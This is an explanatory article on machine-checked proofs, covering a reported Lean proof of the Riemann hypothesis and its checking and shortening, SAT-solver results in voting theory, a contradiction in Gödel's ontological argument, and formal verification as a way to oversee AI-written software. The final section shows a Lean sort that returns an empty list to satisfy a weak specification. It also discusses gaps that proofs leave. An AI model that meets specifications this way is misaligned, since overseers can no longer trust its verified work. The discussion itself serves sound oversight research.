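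Alpöge said he had released only Lean code because a full written version would be unreadable, and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. On November 23, he wrote on X that this had been a joke and apologised for the reactions to it, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The joke didn't affect the Lean files, but it misled people. For example, ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* used the figure to estimate that the shortened proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, so that estimate has no basis.

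### One day of checking

The release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times wrote that checking them could take weeks. The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains the Mathlib library, certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof" are correct (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

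Checking the statement was easier because Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that his statement was identical to Mathlib's.

Several programs then checked an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code. They included Lean's official kernel and two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. This extra protection is welcome after the Collatz incident, although one still has to assume that Lean's logic is free of contradiction.

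Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a separate record of his own checks. HeadTopics describes them in detail:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The outside checker nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.
- lean4lean accepted every file too. Five of them first hit a limit on the number of calculation steps, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit.
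- The five main theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis itself, depend on only Lean's three standard axioms.

Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a useful check on the formal statement.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people compiled the files successfully.

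Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This omits the possibility of a mistake in the statement or a contradiction in Lean's logic, but both seem very unlikely. The statement was public long before the proof, and specialists had already examined its awkward case at s = 1. So we have about as much reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis as any theorem with a very long proof.

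### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map the proof and make it smaller. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, as ITHome reports, though that is still more than a million lines. The rest of the code builds the tools for the argument, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had written in Lean before.

The volunteers used programs to delete code the final theorem didn't use. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the smaller version never compiled. Deletion was never likely to achieve much more, because if two files prove the same lemma and the proof uses both copies, a program that looks only for unused code will keep both.

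On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released two rewritten versions. One is as short as they could make it, and the other has more structure and explanation. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives their full lengths:

| Version | Files | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| For readers | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
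| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

Some reports compare the 17.4 million lines with the 76,000, but only the first figure includes blank lines, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the reduction. Even so, at 100 lines an hour, reading the original would take about 87 years of full-time work, while reading the compact version would take about 28 weeks.

Sernau didn't reveal much about his method, but he explained that he replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him simplify steps that had been in different files, which ProofOptimizer can't do because it shortens each lemma's proof separately. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that let him remove everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old question in number theory.

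The rewritten proofs prove the same five main theorems, and Lean's kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accept them. Rubinstein finished his own check of the compact version on November 26 and found no errors. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the new proof in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Anthropic has released the new code under an open licence, so other people may change and republish it, whereas Alpöge had released the original without any licence.

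Someone may well find an even shorter proof. One online commenter said that when Anthropic's version appeared, they had finished about 70% of their own in 35,000 lines, using a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the complete proof would have about 50,000 lines. But the 70% is the commenter's own estimate, and the last 30% could have been the hardest part.

The version for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so its developers evidently thought a longer proof would be easier to follow. It isn't clear how well the longer version works. According to the project's description, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, no mathematician has read the proof in full, and there is no accompanying paper.

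### Three thousand pages of explanation

Rubinstein has done the most to explain the proof. He published an outline in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000. The proof constructs more complicated objects that are highly divisible, then shows that they can't be very large.

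A simplified calculation shows where Claude's √X may come from. Let E be the difference between the von Mangoldt sum and X. In a chain of m theta lifts, each lift adds to the divisibility in proportion to E, so the total gain is about m × E. The errors one has to allow for also increase with m, roughly like m². Suppose the limits on size require m × E to be at most X + m². Dividing by m gives

E ≤ X/m + m.

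If X is 10,000, a chain of 10 lifts shows that E is at most 1,010, and so does a chain of 1,000. A chain of √X lifts, here 100, gives the best limit, 200. In general, the best limit is 2√X, the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. The real error terms are far more complicated, but readers can still see from this example why neither a very short chain nor a very long one would work.

Rubinstein wrote a longer account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages and is incomplete, because several intermediate results don't yet have proofs that a researcher could readily follow. It predates the shortened proof by three days, and because Sernau replaced some of the arguments, it may not describe the newer code.

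Two other expositions are much longer. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155. Both reconstruct the argument in ordinary mathematical language and help readers connect it with the Lean code. AI systems did much of the writing, and Root.cz reports that no independent person has reviewed either text in full. A third account, by Holtz, has only six pages. It reportedly proves that the hypothesis follows if a certain bound holds, but it doesn't prove the bound, which may be most of the difficulty.

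People have made more progress with a side result. In another footnote, Alpöge suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne that extends the kind of square-root limit in Stepanov's problem to far more general situations. Someone uploaded an AI-generated account of this proof to the website Hexagon. Zhang found that account poorly polished and rewrote it in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (2026) to make the argument clearer, without claiming originality.

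The new proof of Deligne's theorem may contain one of the ideas that led to the Riemann proof, in a setting where specialists can study it without reading 76,000 lines of code. It doesn't make mathematicians any surer that the theorem is true, because they already had three proofs of it. Zhang warns that only the analytic core of the new argument is elementary.

It is too early to tell whether the proof as a whole contains an important new idea. In March, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. According to Understanding AI, the original proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to judge whether it contains either. The shortened version should make this easier, but only once specialists have had time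 to read it.

### OpenAI's weaker result

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which is a smaller example of what happens when people work with a machine's argument. The hypothesis states that, for some fixed number less than 1, no zero of the zeta function has a larger real part. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two papers give 7/8 and 11/12 as such numbers.

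With an exponent of 7/8, the von Mangoldt sum differs from X by at most about X^(7/8). When X is 10¹⁶, that is 10¹⁴, a million times the 10⁸ the full hypothesis gives. The result was still a major advance, because nobody had previously proved such a limit with any fixed exponent below 1.

Radziwiłł said he could summarise the 49-page argument in half a page. That summary would have room for the main idea but not for the estimates that make it work, so his remark doesn't mean that anyone has shortened the proof to that length.

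Ji set out to write a shorter and more readable proof, and explains where most of the shortening comes from. Ji chooses different functions, for which some troublesome terms vanish, and cites a theorem by de Faveri instead of proving two estimates separately. The paper also deals with a single zeta function rather than a whole family.

Ji's shorter proof gives a much weaker result, with an exponent of 599/600 instead of 7/8. When X is 10¹⁶, X^(599/600) is about 94% of X, and X has to reach 10⁶⁰⁰ before the limit falls to 10% of X. The shorter proof could still be a good choice for someone who wants to know why any such limit exists, but anyone who needs the strongest limit has to go back to OpenAI's papers. Sernau's rewrite is more impressive in this respect, because it had to prove the same theorems as the original.

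### Building on a proof that nobody has read

Many results that mathematicians proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version now hold without that assumption, and new papers have begun to use Alpöge's theorem directly. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (Hughes, 2026), for example, studies how often a quantity related to the zeros strays far from its average. Hughes cites Alpöge's announcement, the Lean files and Sutherland's record of his checks because there is no readable proof to cite.

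As a precaution, Hughes proves every result from a single inequality and uses Alpöge's theorem only to show that the inequality holds. Hughes also keeps the words "under RH" when describing earlier work, so that readers can see which proofs depend on the hypothesis. If someone found a problem with the Lean proof, readers could easily tell what still held.

On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to *Dedekind zeta functions*, which do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for whole numbers. The extension covers two kinds of system, totally real fields and CM fields. Some cases already followed from Alpöge's theorem. For numbers of the form a + bi, for example, the Dedekind zeta function is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by the L-function 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, so its zeros are the zeros of those two functions. The Dedekind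 zeta function of the system built from a root of x³ − 4x + 1 has no such factorisation into Dirichlet L-functions, so that case is new.

Axiom Math's proof is less secure than Alpöge's because it assumes three results from the literature as axioms. An independent check on November 30 confirmed that the code compiles and uses only those three, but Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that each one matches the published theorem it represents. Buzzard's review of the unit distance counterexample found mistakes in this kind of match.

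### A rival manuscript and the prize

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a different proof without help from AI. Masullo had shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. According to thezvi, Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

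Nobody has yet confirmed that the argument works, and the Lean proof doesn't depend on it. If the argument can be repaired, mathematicians will have a proof whose author can answer questions about every step, and it could explain the theorem better.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians around the world accept it. Alpöge hasn't published a paper, though he has said he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". Even if he had published one by the end of November, the institute couldn't have considered awarding the prize before late 2028.

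## Axioms about voting, metaphysics and software

Most Lean proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, and few mathematicians object to any of them. People also reason from axioms about elections, God and computer programs. These axioms are about things outside mathematics, so they can be false, and they can also contradict each other. A proof checker treats them like any other axioms, but a valid proof from a false axiom is no evidence for its conclusion.

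### Searching for principles that conflict

Voting theorists write down the conditions a fair voting rule should meet and then ask whether any rule can meet them all. An *impossibility theorem* shows that no rule can.

Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, looked for such theorems about a question that comes up when an election ends in a tie. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c. Is a tie between a and c, which someone will break in an unknown way, better or worse for this voter than a win for b? To answer such questions, the voter has to rank sets of options as well as single options. Two principles seem reasonable:

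- Dominance: adding an option to a set improves the set if the option is better than everything in it, and makes the set worse if the option is worse than everything in it.
- Independence: if one set is better than another, adding the same new option to both doesn't reverse the order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg showed in 1984 that no ranking satisfies both principles once there are six options. Six options form 63 sets, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways to rank those sets, so no computer could try every ranking. Geist and Endriss used a SAT solver instead. They needed at most 4,005 true-or-false variables, nearly all of which represent claims such as "set A is at least as good as set B", and the solver found the conflict in about five seconds.

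This settles the case of exactly six options. Geist and Endriss proved a general lemma that extends such results to any larger number. If someone had a suitable ranking for ten options, we could delete four of them, along with every set that contains any of those four. A principle that starts with "for every set" or "for every option" would still hold, because there would be fewer sets and options for which it could fail. That would leave a suitable ranking for six options, which the solver has ruled out.

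The lemma doesn't hold for every principle. For example, "there are at least seven options" is true of ten options but not of six. Geist and Endriss therefore allow "there is" only in the form "there is an option in this set", since a set remains after options are deleted only if all its members remain.

They then tested every combination of 20 principles from the literature, about a million in all, with up to eight options. The search took about one day instead of the roughly 100 it would have taken at one second per case, because adding a principle never removes a conflict and dropping one never creates one, so one answer often settled many other cases. It found 312,432 conflicting combinations, each containing at least one of 84 minimal ones, which are the impossibility theorems.

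Some of the 84 theorems are dull, such as the one that nobody can both prefer certainty to risk and prefer risk to certainty. The most surprising one contradicts a theorem published in 2000, according to which a particular ranking satisfies four principles. Another researcher pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates one of them, independence, but nobody had shown that every other ranking also violates at least one of the principles. After the solver found the conflict, Geist and Endriss wrote a short proof by hand. Their proof uses four options, a, b, c and d, ordered from best to worst.

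1. A cautious voter prefers {b} to {a, c}. Adding d to both, {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
2. By dominance, {c, d} is better than {d}. Adding a to both, {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
3. Since a is better than b, {a, d} is better than {b, d}.

Together these make {b, d} better than itself, which is impossible.

Geist and Endriss say such proofs were much easier to write once they knew which principles conflicted and how many options were needed. They also had the program leave out each of the four principles in turn. Each time it found a ranking that satisfied the other three, so the theorem needs all four.

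The proof doesn't show which principle to give up. Someone who enjoys a gamble may prefer {a, c} to {b} and reject the first step. The theorem is still correct, but it gives that person no reason to abandon the other three principles.

### A readable proof from a SAT solver

A SAT solver's certificate can be far too long to read. A *minimal unsatisfiable set* is often more useful to people. It is a group of constraints that can't all hold, but that can all hold if one removes any one of them. Here are five statements about a door:

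- The fire alarm is ringing.
- When the alarm rings, the door is unlocked.
- When the alarm rings, the power is off.
- When the power is off, the door is locked.
- The door is red.

The first four form a minimal unsatisfiable set. An engineer who sees only those four will understand the problem immediately, though somebody still has to decide which rule to change. A large collection of constraints can contain many minimal unsatisfiable sets of very different sizes, so it helps to look for a small one.

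*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) applies this method to the *no-show paradox*, in which a voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. Hervé Moulin had proved that with at least four options and 25 voters, no voting rule can avoid the paradox and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Brandt and colleagues proved that this holds with as few as 12 voters. With four options and at most 11 voters, a rule can do both.

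Twelve voters can rank four options in more than 10¹⁶ ways, too many to give to a solver. So the researchers first considered only rules that depend on the margins of the two-way votes. Even then, the problem for up to 15 voters had 50 million variables and 2 billion constraints, and the solver took 50 minutes.

To get a small minimal set, they first looked for a small group of elections that already led to a conflict, then removed individual constraints. This often made the set about ten times smaller. Another program drew the set as a diagram, with arrows between elections to show voters arriving or leaving.

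The first proof covered only the restricted kind of rule. The researchers noticed that it used just 10 of the 24 possible ballots and that every election in it contained the same four ballots. They ran the solver again on elections with these features, this time allowing any rule. The constraints still conflicted, and the researchers derived the final proof from a small minimal set of conflicting constraints.

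The proof starts with ten voters. Each ballot lists the options from best to worst.

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| abdc | 2 |
| bdca | 3 |
| cabd | 3 |
| dcab | 2 |

Suppose a rule always elects the Condorcet winner and never produces the paradox. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves the table unchanged, so we can assume that a or b wins. If two more voters arrive with the ballot abcd, voting can't give them a worse result, so the winner is still a or b.

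**If a wins** and two bdca voters leave, a must still win. Those voters rank a last, so if another option won without them, they would have done better by not voting. If an acdb voter then joins, a must win again. But c now beats every other option by 6 votes to 5.

**If b wins,** b still wins after one dcab voter leaves, because that voter ranks b last. If two cabd voters then leave, the winner is b or d, because d is the only option they like less than b.

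- If it is b, let two badc voters arrive. Then b must still win, but a beats b and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.
- If it is d, let one abcd voter leave and three dcba voters arrive. Then d must still win, but b beats a and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.

In every case, the rule fails to elect a Condorcet winner, so no such rule exists. The proof also covers elections with more than four options, if every voter ranks the extra ones last.

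Anyone can check this by hand, and none of the elections has more than 12 voters. The swap that halves the work came from the solver's output. Brandt and colleagues hadn't built it into the problem, and as far as they knew, no earlier proof had used it.

The result for 11 voters is much harder to understand. The rule that avoids the paradox is a table with 1,204,215 rows, one for each possible pattern of margins. In 99.8% of rows it agrees with a well-known rule called *maximin*, which elects an option whose worst two-way result is the least bad. The exceptions matter because a rule that always elects a maximin winner can't avoid the paradox with seven voters. A committee could use the table, but it would be hard to explain to the losing side why they lost.

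### A missing clause in Gödel's argument

In 1970 Kurt Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a sketch of a proof that God exists. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument*, go through the fuller manuscript found among Gödel's papers. It is about "positive" properties, a term Gödel doesn't define. His assumptions include these:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
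- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An *essence* of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

Gödel shows that being God-like would be an essence of any God-like being. Such a being would also have necessary existence, because necessary existence is a positive property. So if there were a God-like being, there would necessarily be one. In the logic he uses, it follows that if a God-like being is possible, one must exist. He then argues that one is possible.

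Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument*, report that the theorem prover LEO-II found a contradiction in Gödel's assumptions in 2013. Knowing that there was a contradiction didn't tell them what had gone wrong. It took them a long time to understand LEO-II's derivation, and they had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle. They also had to hide the technical translation that let LEO-II reason about what is possible and necessary. The argument that came out of this work is short:

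1. Nothing can be different from itself. So it is trivially true that anything different from itself would have every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can have this one, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Since nothing can have it, necessary existence also implies every property, for the same reason as in step 1.
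5. Necessary existence is supposed to be positive, so every property is positive. But a property and its negation can't both be positive.

The key step is step 2, which Benzmüller and Scott call the "empty essence lemma". It suggests an easy repair, which is to require that an essence of a thing be a property the thing has. Scott had put this condition into his version because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Gödel had included it in earlier notes, so he may have forgotten it. Benzmüller and Scott found a second repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but stops impossible properties from implying everything.

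It's debatable how much LEO-II discovered. Benzmüller and Scott note that the philosopher Robert Adams had already seen that an impossible property would be an essence of everything and that this had undesirable consequences, though he didn't say the axioms were inconsistent. The mathematician Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug" in a mailing-list exchange to which Benzmüller (2022) replied in *Odifreddi*. That seems right, since the condition is easy to add and the argument then works. Still, the axioms had been widely discussed for decades, and a program derived the contradiction automatically.

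Provers confirm that the existence of a God-like being follows necessarily from the axioms, given the repaired definition and Gödel's assumption that combining any number of positive properties gives a positive property. Another program confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding an example that satisfies them, a world containing a single God-like being. Consistent axioms can still be false, however, and these also imply that everything true is necessarily true, so if it rained this morning, it had to rain. Many people would rather reject one of the axioms than accept that, although Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have welcomed it.

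The proof also doesn't depend on what "positive" means. Benzmüller and Scott show that if we state the axioms for negative properties instead, the same reasoning proves that an evil being necessarily exists. This being has exactly the same properties as the God-like one. A proof checker accepts both arguments equally, so anyone who prefers the first needs a reason from outside the proof.

### Checking what a program is supposed to do

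People have proposed using formal proofs to supervise AI systems that write software. An AI system would write a program together with a proof that the program meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. A proof assistant would check the proof, so people would only have to check the specification.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that people need to understand a theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions, but not every line of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a short statement, though its proof is beyond most readers. Miranda is responding to the fact that models write text faster than anyone can read it, and to a colleague's observation that some students were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda adds that tests of how well models grade prose proofs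 measure a skill that formal checking will soon make unnecessary.

Proofs are getting cheaper, and AI agents have proved theorems about software for about a dollar each. Companies also verify real products this way. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

The specification is a harder problem. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts numbers and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. This Lean program meets the specification:

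```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program returns an empty list for every input, which meets the specification because an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

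Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but not an email program or a hospital's record system. A specification that covers everything such a program should do could be nearly as long as the program. Even a short specification can be hard to check. Gödel was one of the greatest logicians of the twentieth century, and the axioms and definitions in his manuscript fit on a sheet or two of paper, but they were inconsistent.

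Miranda also suggests that mathematics could express most of what people care about, even love. That may be true, but someone would still have to judge whether a proposed definition of love was right.

### What a proof about software leaves out

Even a correct specification doesn't protect against every attack. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a proof rules out attacks that depend on a mismatch between the program and its specification, but not those that depend on a mismatch between the specification and the world, or on side channels, such as the time a program takes to run.

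Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. One could prove that it accepts only the correct password. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can work out one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion. The proof is still valid because the specification doesn't cover how long the program takes.

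The tools that run a program can also have faults. Lean programs run as compiled code, so a proof about the source code helps only if the compiled version behaves the same way. The bug Trail of Bits found in Lean's text-handling code was of this kind.

These gaps matter more when the specification is about the physical world. In *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono describes *guaranteed safe AI* as an approach in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that others can verify. Miyazono's organisation, Atlas Computing, uses this approach to develop narrow AI systems with numerical safety guarantees. *Proofs, Not Prayers* presents a related research agenda, "scalable formal oversight", which aims to use mostly formal methods to prevent catastrophes from rapidly improving AI.

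Guaranteeing that an action is safe requires a specification of what counts as safe and a mathematical model of what the action will do. For a program that controls a drug pump, the specification might be that a patient must never have more than 10 mg of the drug in their body, and the model might assume that the body removes half of the drug every four hours. If the pump gives 5 mg every four hours, the amount just after each dose is 5 mg, then 7.5 mg, then 8.75 mg, and it never exceeds 10 mg. A proof assistant can check this easily.

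If a patient has weak kidneys and needs eight hours to remove half of the drug, the amount passes 10 mg at the third dose and eventually approaches 17 mg. The proof and the program contain no mistakes, and the specification may be right too, if 10 mg is the safe limit. But the model of the patient is wrong, and no proof assistant could have detected that.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who created a widely used software testing tool, argues that the gaps between a specification, the program that implements it and reality are a serious difficulty for every formal method. He also argues that nobody can reason formally about the weights of an AI model, the numbers set by training, because even a small model has a few billion of them.

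The objection about weights is strongest against attempts to prove that a model itself will behave well. It is much weaker when the model only has to write a program and a proof, because a proof assistant can check those without knowing the weights. The objection about reality applies in both cases. Proofs are still useful, since many failures come from programs that don't meet their specifications, but the objection is a good reason to treat verification as one layer of protection among several, as *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* does. A hospital could also measure the drug in the patient's blood and stop the pump when the level got too high, which would protect the patient with weak kidneys even though the proof didn't.
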